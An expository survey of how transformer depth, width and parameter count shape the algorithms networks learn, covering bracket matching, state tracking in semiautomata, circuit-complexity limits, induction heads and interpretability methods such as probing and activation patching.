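# How Model Width, Depth and Parameter Count Change Which Algorithm Training Finds

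## What it means for size to change the algorithm a network learns

A neural network computes an output from an input through layers of arithmetic. Training on examples sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, so nobody writes down the network's algorithm and researchers have to work it out afterwards. Here, a trained network's algorithm means the sequence of intermediate quantities it computes between input and output. Researchers have found that networks trained on the same data can learn different algorithms. Two networks can also give the same answers by different algorithms. The number of layers, their width and the total number of weights all affect which algorithm a network learns. Several other factors do too, and their effects are hard to separate.

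Two rules for checking strings of brackets give a small example. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones when the string is read from left to right. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()))`, but only the counting rule accepts `))((`, which has two brackets of each kind in an impossible order. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks on a million strings for which the two rules always agree. Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of that sort. On strings like `))((`, some networks rejected nearly all of them and others accepted nearly all.

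Which rule a network learned depended a good deal on its depth. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two-layer networks leaned towards nesting more than three-layer ones did. No one could have predicted from the 99 percent figure alone how any of these networks would treat an unfamiliar string.

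### The parts of a transformer

The bracket networks are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains what each part of a transformer does. The input is a row of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single brackets. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block.

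Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel. For position *i*, a head computes attention weights A(i, j) that sum to one over the positions *j* it can draw on. It multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a matrix, averages the results using the attention weights, and multiplies that average by a second matrix. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the result back to the original length.

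Each part adds its result to a running sum, the residual stream, rather than overwriting the vector. All later layers take their input from this sum, and a final step converts it into scores for the possible outputs. A layer can therefore build on the results of earlier layers but not later ones. In the bracket networks, Li and colleagues found heads that pick out the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and none of these heads were in a first layer. They suggest this may be why one-layer networks never learned nesting. This is plausible because such a head needs a running count, which an earlier part of the network has to supply.

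### Depth, width and parameter count

Depth is the number of layers, and so the number of steps a network can compute in sequence in a single pass. Some long computations still fit into few layers through shortcut solutions. Width is the number of values a layer holds side by side. A transformer has several widths. The embedding width is the length of the vector in the running sum, the hidden-layer width is the length of the expanded list inside the MLP block, and the attention width is the number of heads times the number of values in each.

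Papers use "width" to mean different things. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) widened their networks by adding heads of 64 values each, which increased the embedding width proportionally. Li and colleagues also call the number of heads "width", but they kept the embedding width at 64 and divided it among more or fewer heads, so the number of weights stayed the same.

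The parameter count is the total number of trained weights. For a transformer of standard proportions, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, use the approximation

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

where width means embedding width. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) derives the 12 matrix by matrix. With embedding width *d*, attention uses three matrices of *d* × *d* weights to compute the shares and the vectors to be averaged, and a fourth to return the result to the running sum, which makes 4*d*². The MLP block has a hidden layer four times as wide as the embedding, so it needs one matrix of *d* × 4*d* and another of 4*d* × *d*, or 8*d*² together. A network with 12 layers and width 768 thus has 12 × 12 × 768², or about 85 million parameters.

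That figure omits the embedding tables. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) gives a formula that includes them. With the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and inputs of 1,024 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used, the same network has about 124 million parameters. Including embeddings in the count can make depth appear to matter more. When Kaplan and colleagues included them, performance seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers as well as on the total parameter count, but when they left them out, networks of different depths followed the same trend, except those with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions.

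Parameter count grows with the square of width, so halving the width and quadrupling the number of layers leaves it unchanged. A network with 48 layers and width 384 and one with 3 layers and width 1,536 each have 85 million parameters, the same as the 12-layer network. Kaplan and colleagues found that such differences in shape hardly affect how well a language model predicts text. A model with 6 layers and width 4,288 had a loss (average prediction error) within 3 percent of that of a model with 48 layers and width 1,600. Similar loss doesn't show that the two models work the same way, since the bracket networks also had nearly equal accuracy despite working differently.

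### What a size allows and what training finds

An algorithm is representable at a given size if some setting of the weights would carry it out. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step rather than trying every setting, so it may never reach one that works, even if one exists. A claim that small networks "can't" do something may therefore mean that no setting of the weights would work, that training never reaches one that does, or that it reaches one only occasionally.

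Zhao and colleagues trained enough networks to separate the effect of size from that of the random seed. In one task, the network receives two numbers and must write out every number from the first to the second. They trained on counts of up to 30 numbers, tested on counts of 60, and repeated the training from 250 seeds at each size. With one layer, no run succeeded on the longer counts at any width they tried, although all were almost perfect at the lengths seen in training. With two layers, only about a quarter of the runs failed, so a researcher who trained a single two-layer network could have seen either result.

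Every one-layer network failed, which suggests that no one-layer network of these widths can represent a general method of counting. A search can miss a solution that exists, though, so proving this would take a mathematical argument about the architecture.

The same task also shows that the share of runs that succeed can change independently of how accurate the successful runs are. With depth held at four layers, widening the network first lowered average accuracy on long counts and then raised it. The average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though accuracy among the successful runs rose steadily throughout.

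### How researchers identify an algorithm

The most direct method is to compare outputs on inputs for which the candidate algorithms give different answers, such as the string `))((`. This method depends on having the right candidates. Li and colleagues found a group of one-layer networks that followed neither rule on such strings and instead accepted any that began with an opening bracket. Comparing outputs also can't distinguish between two algorithms that are both always right, so in that case one has to examine the network's internal computations. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two such algorithms, Clock and Pizza, for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do.

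Probing means training a second, small model to recover some quantity from a network's internal values. In a bracket network, that quantity might be the number of brackets still open at each position. Success shows that the information is present, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that it does not show that the network uses it. A network that only compares totals might well carry the same running tally. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) notes, by analogy with neuroscience, that being able to decode objects from signals in the retina would not mean that the retina recognizes objects. The same paper warns that a powerful enough probe can memorize random labels, in which case its accuracy reveals little about the network. Researchers therefore often prefer simple linear probes, though these can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

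Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its internal values. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher stores the internal values from the first run, then repeats the second run, replacing the values at one layer and position with the stored ones. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the stored values carried the information that distinguishes the landmarks, and the rest of the network used it.

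Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap determines what it tests. Copying a part's values from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether that part is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying spoiled values into a working run tests whether the behaviour needs that part. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, spoiling one changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. If the network needs both heads, restoring only one changes nothing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a successful patch identifies one sufficient route, while others may work equally well. A patch also gives information only about what differs between the two inputs. For example, if two sentences about which country a political leader leads differ only in the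 leader's name, patching between them will not find the parts that make the answer a country.

Ablation removes part of a network, by setting its values to zero or to their average over many inputs, and measures how much performance drops. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly better founded, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. The drop can understate the part's role, since other attention heads sometimes compensate. In one study Heimersheim and Nanda cite, those heads made up for about 70 percent of the drop.

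Li and colleagues forced every head in their bracket networks to attend equally to all positions. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percent on average on ordinary strings, but it changed substantially on the unusual strings. It rose in networks with one kind of nesting-related head, so those heads had been interfering with the nesting rule even though their presence was a good sign that a network followed it. An ablation therefore needs testing on inputs that show which rule a network follows, as well as on ordinary inputs, where these attention patterns seemed to matter little.

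### What else can change along with size

Even when it is clear which algorithm a network learned, something other than size may have caused the change. The most common alternative explanation is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports image classifiers whose best learning rate shifted about tenfold as the hidden-layer width went from 256 to 8,192. At the best rate for the narrowest network, the widest performed very badly or failed to train. An experimenter who tuned the learning rate only on the narrow network could easily, and wrongly, attribute the result to width.

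That paper's remedy is to scale the starting weights and each layer's learning rate with width, so that one setting suits all widths. This helps a great deal, but *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) describes a small network scaled this way whose best learning rate still jumped at width 8,192. The 2025 paper suggests that a different layer may have begun to do most of the learning, in which case the jump would reflect a real change in mechanism.

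The starting weights can matter as much as size. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found that slightly changing the scale of the starting weights switched networks from one sorting method to another as completely as changing the width did. Few experiments fully rule out the effects of settings other than size. Zhao and colleagues ran many seeds but used one learning rate per task at every size, so some of their trend may reflect how well that rate suited each network.

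Training length is another confound. Kaplan and colleagues showed that larger language models reach a given loss in fewer steps, so small and large networks trained for the same number of steps are at different stages of learning. The stage can determine which algorithm a researcher finds. For example, some of the one-layer bracket networks that ended with the counting rule had earlier judged unusual strings by their first bracket.

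Width and depth often change together, especially in commercial families of language models, so a difference in what the models learn can't be attributed to either one alone. Holding the parameter count fixed doesn't solve this, because a deeper network must then be narrower somewhere. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) offsets added depth by narrowing only the hidden layer of the MLP blocks, and leaves the attention in each layer unchanged. This is a sensible compromise, but the deeper networks still have more attention in total.

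Reporting only the best seed can make a minority outcome look like the normal one. If one run in four finds a certain algorithm, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of ten runs finds it. Training only one model per size, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the usual practice in scaling studies, leaves the outcome to luck. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) sets a better example by including all eight of its language models in its table of results, even the three that failed to train properly.

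## Tracking a changing state with few layers

Depth should matter most in tasks that seem to need one step of computation for each item of input. Suppose someone shuffles three cups 100 times and asks for their order after each shuffle. The obvious method is to update the order after every shuffle, but a transformer with 12 layers can't make 100 sequential updates in a single pass. Networks with about that many layers still learn to give all 100 answers correctly, so they must use a method with fewer sequential steps.

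The standard description of such a task is a semiautomaton. It has a finite set of states Q, a finite set of inputs Σ, and a transition rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next input:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

In the cup example, the states are the six possible orders and the inputs are the shuffles. The starting state q₀ is fixed. The network receives a sequence of T inputs and must output the state after each one.

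### Three ways to find a parity

The simplest interesting case is parity. The state is a single bit that starts at 0. An input of 1 flips it and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged, so the state shows whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For example, the input 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 has five ones, so the final state is 1. Sparse parity, in which only a few unknown positions count, is a different task.

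The step-by-step method makes eight updates and passes through the states 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Each update needs the result of the one before, so a transformer using this method needs one layer per input.

The pairwise method takes three rounds for eight bits. In round 1, every position combines its own bit with the bit one place to the left, giving 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. In round 2, it combines its result with the result two places to the left, and in round 3 with the result four places to the left. Position 8 then holds the parity of bits 7 and 8 after round 1, of bits 5 to 8 after round 2, and of all eight bits after round 3. Doubling the length of the input adds one round.

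The counting method adds up the ones at each position and takes the remainder after division by two ("mod 2").

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pairwise, after round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise, after round 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise, after round 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
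| Count of ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Count mod 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single transformer layer can count the ones in an input of any length. An attention head that weights all positions so far equally computes the fraction of ones, which gives the count when combined with the position. The MLP block then converts the count into a remainder. With ordinary units, it has to treat each possible count as a separate case, so its hidden layer must be wider for longer inputs.

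### What a given depth allows

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* how far these savings extend beyond parity. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T. Some shortcuts are too wide to be practical. For example, ten layers could each process ten inputs at once, but with eight possible inputs at each step, a layer would need a width of around 8¹⁰, or about a billion. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for shortcuts whose width grows no faster than some fixed power of T.

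Their most general theorem is that the pairwise method works for every semiautomaton. A transformer with log₂ T layers, rounded up, can report all the states for T inputs, so 7 layers are enough for 100 inputs and 10 for 1,000. The width depends on the number of states, |Q|, not on the number of inputs. An embedding width of 2|Q| + 2 and a hidden-layer width of the order of |Q|² are enough.

The construction works because the network combines transitions instead of states. Consider a counter on a line of three cells, where a move into a wall has no effect. "Left" sends cells 1, 2 and 3 to cells 1, 1 and 2, which the network can store as the list [1, 1, 2]. "Right" is [2, 3, 3]. Left followed by right is [2, 2, 3], which the network can compute without the counter's starting position. Combining these lists is associative, meaning that (ab)(cd) gives the same result as ((ab)c)d, so the network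 can combine the lists for neighbouring stretches of input in parallel. In each layer, one attention head fetches the list from an earlier position, 1 place back in the first layer, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on. Another head keeps the list already at the current position, and the MLP block composes the two.

For many semiautomata, the depth need not grow with the input length. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite semiautomaton can be factored into simple parts, somewhat as a whole number factors into primes. In solvable semiautomata, each part is either a counter that wraps around, like the parity bit, or a memory that keeps its value until an input overwrites it. A single transformer layer can carry out either kind of part. For a memory, an attention head can find the current value by attending to the most recent overwrite.

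The parts form a cascade, in which each part receives the input and the states of the parts before it. For example, a toy train on a ring of four stations has two inputs, "advance" and "reverse", and its state is its station and direction of travel. One counter tracks the number of reversals mod 2, which gives the direction. A second counter adds 1 for each forward advance and subtracts 1 for each backward one, mod 4, which gives the station. Two layers are therefore enough for an input sequence of any length, even though the order of the inputs matters.

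Liu and colleagues prove that such a constant-depth solution exists for every solvable semiautomaton, but it can require a large network. Their bound on the number of layers grows as |Q|² log |Q|, and their bound on the hidden-layer width grows far faster. With a few dozen states and only 100 inputs, the seven-layer pairwise solution may well be shallower than the constant-depth one.

Tracking position on a line of cells takes far fewer layers. Moves into a wall have no effect, so the position depends on the order of the moves as well as how many go left and right. For example, from the leftmost cell, left then right ends in cell 2, while right then left ends in cell 1. But every move after the last visit to an end cell changes the position, so the network can find the current position by adding the net movement since that visit to the position of that end cell. Liu and colleagues show that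 two layers can do this for any number of cells and any length of input. The result relies on a maximum operation that ordinary MLP blocks lack. Without it, the network needs either a depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of cells or a hidden layer whose width grows exponentially with that number.

### Why five objects are harder than four

Tracking the order of four shuffled objects is a solvable task, meaning that it can be broken down into counters, but tracking the order of five is not. Any reordering is either even or odd, depending on the number of two-object swaps it takes, and a counter mod 2 can track which. For four objects, the even reorderings break down further into counters. For five objects, the 60 even reorderings form a group called A₅, and no counter can be split off from it.

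Whether a constant number of layers could still be enough for five objects depends on a question about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when each gate takes a small fixed number of inputs, the number of gates grows no faster than a power of T, and the depth grows as log T. TC0 is the class that constant-depth circuits can solve under the same limit on the number of gates, when a gate may take any number of inputs and may output their majority value. A transformer of fixed depth resembles a TC0 circuit because each attention head can sum over the whole input in one step.

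Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, but nobody knows whether they are equal. David Barrington proved in 1986 that keeping track of five shuffled objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. If a transformer of constant depth and moderate width could do this for inputs of every length, TC0 would equal NC1. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that, unless TC0 = NC1, no such transformer can simulate a non-solvable semiautomaton on long enough inputs. They assume that the network stores its numbers with a precision of about log T bits, since unlimited precision would let even a tiny network do unrealistically powerful computations.

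Most researchers expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but no proof either way seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Known lower bounds for threshold circuits were still modest in summer 2026. Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR*, proved that certain two-layer circuits need nearly T³ wires for a problem chosen from a class far harder than NC1. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require a bound that covers every constant depth, for a problem inside NC1. In November, an AI-assisted proof separated VP from VNP, two classes of algebraic computation, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it supplies no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

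### Adding layers compared with adding width

The negative theorem applies to inputs of unlimited length. A network with a fixed number of layers can still handle five objects up to some length, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how that length grows with depth in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. The earlier logarithmic-depth construction needed different weights for each input length and left out the residual stream. Their construction includes the residual stream and uses the same weights at every length. It runs a block of eight layers about log₂ T times, followed by nine final layers. The same approach can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph by repeatedly doubling the length of the known paths, a method related to pointer doubling.

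If the layers need not repeat, the construction takes 4 × log₂ T + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 inputs and 80 layers for about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 inputs for 32 layers, which is the result without rounding.) A solution certainly exists at these lengths, but a cleverer construction might handle more inputs with the same number of layers.

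Width is a poor substitute for depth in tracking state. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its embedding width grows polynomially with the input length. So unless TC0 = NC1, a fixed-depth transformer can track state over increasingly long inputs only if its width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. Letting the model write out intermediate steps doesn't help either if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length.

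To find out what happens in training, Merrill and Sabharwal gave transformers 100 million sequences of even reorderings of five objects, with lengths of up to 1,024. One series of networks had an embedding width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each size they took the best of several random seeds and recorded the last position at which accuracy was at least 95 percent. Two formulas fitted the results closely:

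layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8

length = 7.2 × log₂(width) − 41.7

Doubling the length thus took about five more layers, while doubling the width added only about seven positions. A network with 24 layers and width 512 has about as many weights as one with 6 layers and width 1,024, roughly 75 million (approximately 12 × layers × width²). According to the fitted formulas, the deep network tracks about 310 reorderings and the wide one about 30.

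This is unusually good evidence that depth matters separately from total size, but weaker evidence for the exact shape of the relationship. The formula for width is based on four widths and on lengths of about 30 or less, a range too short to show that the required width grows exponentially. Both formulas also describe only the best run at each size.

### What training reaches

Liu and colleagues had earlier tested a much wider range of tasks, training transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, including counters, lines of cells, nested brackets and permutation groups. Every network had embedding and hidden-layer widths of 512. The inputs were random sequences of length 100. Even with only two possible inputs per step, there are more than 10³⁰ such sequences, so no network could have memorized the answers. For each task, there was at least one depth at which the best of 20 runs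 got more than 99 percent of the states right on new sequences.

For six of the tasks, the table gives the fewest layers with which the best run reached 99 percent accuracy, and the median run's accuracy at that depth.

| Task | States | Solvable | Fewest layers for 99% (best run) | Median run at that depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line of nine cells | 9 | yes | 2 | 100% |
| Train on a ring of four stations | 8 | yes | 3 | 99.7% |
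| Even reorderings of four objects | 12 | yes | 10 | 74.1% |
| All reorderings of four objects | 24 | yes | 13 | 91.0% |
| Even reorderings of five objects | 60 | no | 7 | 77.2% |
| All reorderings of five objects | 120 | no | 13 | 91.2% |

More complicated groups generally took more layers, but the results didn't follow the boundary between solvable and non-solvable tasks, which is central to the theory. The even reorderings of four objects took more layers than the even reorderings of five, although the smaller group is contained in the larger one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger group may be easier to learn because its labels distinguish 60 states rather than 12, and so carry more information. This result is consistent with the theory. At length 100, the pairwise method needs only seven layers for either task, so a constant-depth method has no clear advantage. The experiment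 can't show whether the networks used a constant-depth method.

The number of layers needed also depends on the details of the task. Liu and colleagues' networks tracked even reorderings of five objects over 100 inputs with 7 layers, while the formula from Merrill and Sabharwal gives about 16 layers for that length. One difference is that Liu and colleagues used only three different reorderings as inputs. Layer counts like these are more useful for comparing model sizes within one experiment than as general requirements.

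Training was unstable, even on parity. With two layers, the best parity run reached 99.8 percent accuracy but the median run reached only 83 percent, and the median didn't pass 99 percent until the networks had 16 layers. Since one layer can represent the counting method, the difficulty is in finding a solution. Accuracy sometimes fell as training continued. Adding layers could also lower accuracy. On a task that combines three separate parity bits, the best run scored 100 percent with 10 layers but 80.6 percent with 16.

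High accuracy with so few layers rules out the step-by-step method, but it doesn't show which method the networks used instead. Liu and colleagues looked inside only a few of them. In a four-layer network trained on the line of cells, a head in the first layer attended equally to all earlier positions, as a head that adds up moves would. Heads in the last layer attended to the latest visit to a wall and not to anything before it. Both patterns match the two-layer solution from the theory. This suggests that the network learned a similar solution, but attention patterns alone don't show that it used the information in that way.

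### Where the shortcuts fail

For parity, the networks' mistakes are better evidence. If a network counts the ones and has learned the remainder for each count separately, it should fail on counts that were rare in training. Liu and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 40 random bits, in which ones and zeros were equally likely. Almost all such sequences contain between 10 and 30 ones. They then varied the share of ones in the test sequences from 5 to 95 percent. Accuracy fell as the share moved away from one half, and the errors were concentrated at the counts that were rare in training. The step-by-step method would not have this weakness, because it doesn't use the count.

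The networks did worse on low counts than on high ones, which seems at first to contradict this explanation, since every training sequence passes through low counts near its beginning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to expect low counts only at early positions. Accuracy on low counts improved considerably when the researchers randomly shifted the position numbers during training, which supports this idea.

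Networks trained at length 40 on parity or on nested brackets also lost accuracy sharply on longer inputs. Randomly shifting the position numbers again helped, but didn't restore perfect accuracy. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a state forward from one input to the next, made no errors at any length tested, up to 128.

Transformers can also learn the step-by-step method if they write down their intermediate results. Liu and colleagues placed the correct state after each input in the training sequences. At test time, the network wrote its own prediction there and used it to compute the next state. This alone brought no improvement on longer inputs, since a network can keep using its shortcut instead of the written states. The researchers also had to bias attention towards recent positions, so that the latest state and the next input received most of it. With both changes, the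 transformer stayed accurate on unusual counts and on longer inputs. This method is slower, because 100 inputs now take 100 sequential passes.

The choice of algorithm therefore matters even when both algorithms are correct in theory. A trained network only approximates the counting method, and how well it does so depends on which counts the training data covered.

### Two methods at the same depth

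In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) went further in identifying the method. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who trained the bracket networks.) They trained language models on a million sequences of 100 reorderings, of either three or five objects, to report the order after each reordering. They did most of their detailed analysis on Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model that had already been trained on ordinary text.

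They considered four candidate algorithms. A sequential algorithm would update the order one step at a time and need about 100 layers. A fully parallel algorithm would finish in a constant number of layers. One exists for three objects because their permutation group is solvable, so a mod 2 counter for swaps and a mod 3 counter for rotations are enough. The other two candidates rely on the pairwise method.

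The associative algorithm is the pairwise method. After layer *l*, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2ˡ reorderings, so seven layers cover all 100.

In the parity-associative algorithm, the early layers determine whether the current order is even or odd by counting the odd reorderings so far, as in the one-layer solution for parity. This rules out half of the possible orders, three of the six for three objects and 60 of the 120 for five. The later layers use pairwise combination to determine which of the remaining orders is correct. Li and colleagues know of no earlier proposal to solve the problem this way.

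They mainly used activation patching to tell the algorithms apart. They took a sequence, changed only its first reordering, and ran the model on both versions. Then they reran the changed sequence while restoring the original internal values at one layer, from the first position up to some position *t*. They measured how far the restored stretch had to reach to bring back the original answer. Under the associative algorithm, information about the first reordering moves to later positions at each layer, so the stretch has to double in length with each layer.

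Under the parity-associative algorithm, the outcome depends on whether the changed sequence ends in an order of the same parity as the original. If it does, restoring produces the same doubling pattern. If it doesn't, the wrong parity has already reached the final position by about layer 5. Restoring earlier positions after that layer can bring back the rest of the answer, but the order the model gives still has the wrong parity. Some models showed the doubling pattern for both kinds of change, and others showed it only when the parity stayed the same.

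Probing and patching classified every model the same way. In all the models, a linear probe for the current order grew more accurate with depth at a roughly exponential rate, as expected from pairwise combination. A probe for parity succeeded from the early layers onwards in the parity-associative models, but only at the last layer or not at all in the associative models.

Attention patterns also supported the division. The parity-associative models had early heads that concentrated on odd reorderings, the ones that need counting. In one model for three objects, such a head gave more weight to odd reorderings than to even ones at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative model, no head did so at more than about 3 percent of lengths.

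Li and colleagues note that a model could produce these signatures without following the idealized algorithm exactly. The evidence for the two broad types is still strong, because the patching, probing and attention results all agree, and each could have contradicted the others. No model showed signs of the fully parallel algorithm, even on three objects. A model could implement that algorithm in a constant number of layers, but training produced a method that takes more layers as the input grows.

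The associative models generally handled long inputs better. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98 percent, both for the full order and for its parity. In the associative models, the two lengths were the same. In the parity-associative models, accuracy fell first on the full order, so the weak part was the step that combined, pair by pair, the information still needed once parity was known. In Liu and colleagues' parity networks, by contrast, the weak part was the counting. In another experiment, Li and colleagues lengthened the training sequences in stages. After training on 25 reorderings, all the models were perfectly accurate at that length, but only those that later became associative could already handle 50.

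### How little model size mattered

Changing only the order of the training examples could switch a model from one algorithm to the other. Li and colleagues therefore trained models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, at several sizes and with up to 12 orderings of the data, and counted how often each algorithm appeared. GPT-2 models learned each algorithm about equally often, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Within each group, the proportions changed little with model size.

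The two families differ in several ways, including how they represent positions and whether the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel or one after the other. Li and colleagues didn't test which difference was responsible, but they showed that earlier training can determine which algorithm a model learns. Models first trained to predict whether the final order was even or odd went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This included Pythia models already trained on text, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one. The researchers also first trained randomly initialized models on artificial documents, in which reorderings stood in for words and some tended to occur together. These models always learned the associative algorithm. Training on documents of random reorderings didn't change how often models learned each algorithm, so the extra training alone doesn't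 explain the change.

The finding about size comes from experiments with only three objects, in which Li and colleagues sorted the models by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without repeating the patching and probing. Larger models in these families are usually both deeper and wider, so opposite effects of depth and width could cancel out. Even the smallest standard GPT-2 model has 12 layers, more than the seven rounds that pairwise combination needs for 100 inputs. Every GPT-2 model therefore had too few layers for the step-by-step method and enough for either of the other two, so increasing the size didn't change which methods a model could carry out.

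## Copying and following chains of references

Going from one layer to two changes which algorithm a transformer learns for the induction task, though not for tracking reorderings. The induction task is to find the previous occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. In the string `baebcabebdea`, the current token is the final `a`, and the previous `a`, at position 6, is followed by `b`, so the answer is `b`. The rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

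### What one layer learns instead

Elhage and colleagues trained small language models that had attention but no MLP blocks, and worked out from the weights how the models made predictions. The one-layer models relied on two kinds of statistics. Bigrams record which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Skip-trigrams adjust these odds using one earlier token, so an earlier "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in".

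These statistics cause characteristic errors. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because the current word affects how much attention "keep" gets but not which words "keep" then makes more likely.

Ten of the 12 heads in one model did a crude kind of copying, raising the probability of tokens that had already appeared wherever the training statistics made those tokens plausible. Induction also depends on what came before the token last time. A head scores each earlier position by comparing the vector there with the vector at the current position, and in the first layer each vector holds only its own token and position. To do induction in the example string, a first-layer head would need to pick out the `b` at position 7, but the vector there has no information about the `a` just before it.

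### How two layers solve the task

In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer copies each token into the vector at the next position. The vector at position 7 records both `b` and its predecessor, `a`. A head in the second layer attends to a position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. Elhage and colleagues named this second head an induction head. They tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where statistics from ordinary text don't help, and it attended to the right positions. Most of the model's other heads still behaved like skip-trigrams.

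Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference was below 0.15 at first and rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, at the same time as induction heads formed. It ended up about the same in models of many sizes, but the one-layer model never formed induction heads and did not show this rise.

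The models' mistakes also fit the copying rule. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, they became much better at predicting repeated names but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which came after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

A one-layer model has fewer weights than a deeper one of the same width, which could also explain its failure, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to test the explanation. They let each head blend the vector it searches at each position with the one from the position before, in a proportion set by training. This gives a single layer the information about predecessors that it normally lacks. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. This is strong evidence that ordinary one-layer models fail because they lack a particular step rather than because they have too few weights.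 In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning is mainly correlational.

Two-layer networks can also start with a weaker method. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers that had to infer from each sequence which tokens tend to follow others. They first predicted the next token from how often each token had appeared, then switched abruptly to counting what had followed the current token. The simpler method seemed to delay the better one. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), first-layer heads contributed directly to the answer early in training, perhaps through skip-trigrams. By the end of training, removing this direct contribution lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 percent.

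The one-layer network therefore uses a weaker method, not just a less accurate version of the deeper network's method. It can still predict common phrases but can't reliably continue a new pattern that the text has just introduced.

### How large a single layer would have to be

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can solve this task only if its number of heads times its embedding width times its bits of numerical precision is at least proportional to the input length, *n*. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, a constant width and about log *n* bits.

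The proof uses inputs that alternate between markers and stored bits and end in a question mark. One of the markers is also a question mark, and the correct output is the bit after it. A first-layer head takes a weighted average over all positions, and the stored bits contribute to it in the same way wherever that marker is. The layer therefore compresses the bits into one summary in the same way whichever bit is needed, so the summary must have room for all of them. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that similar arguments apply to recognizing nested brackets, the rule that none of the one-layer bracket networks learned.

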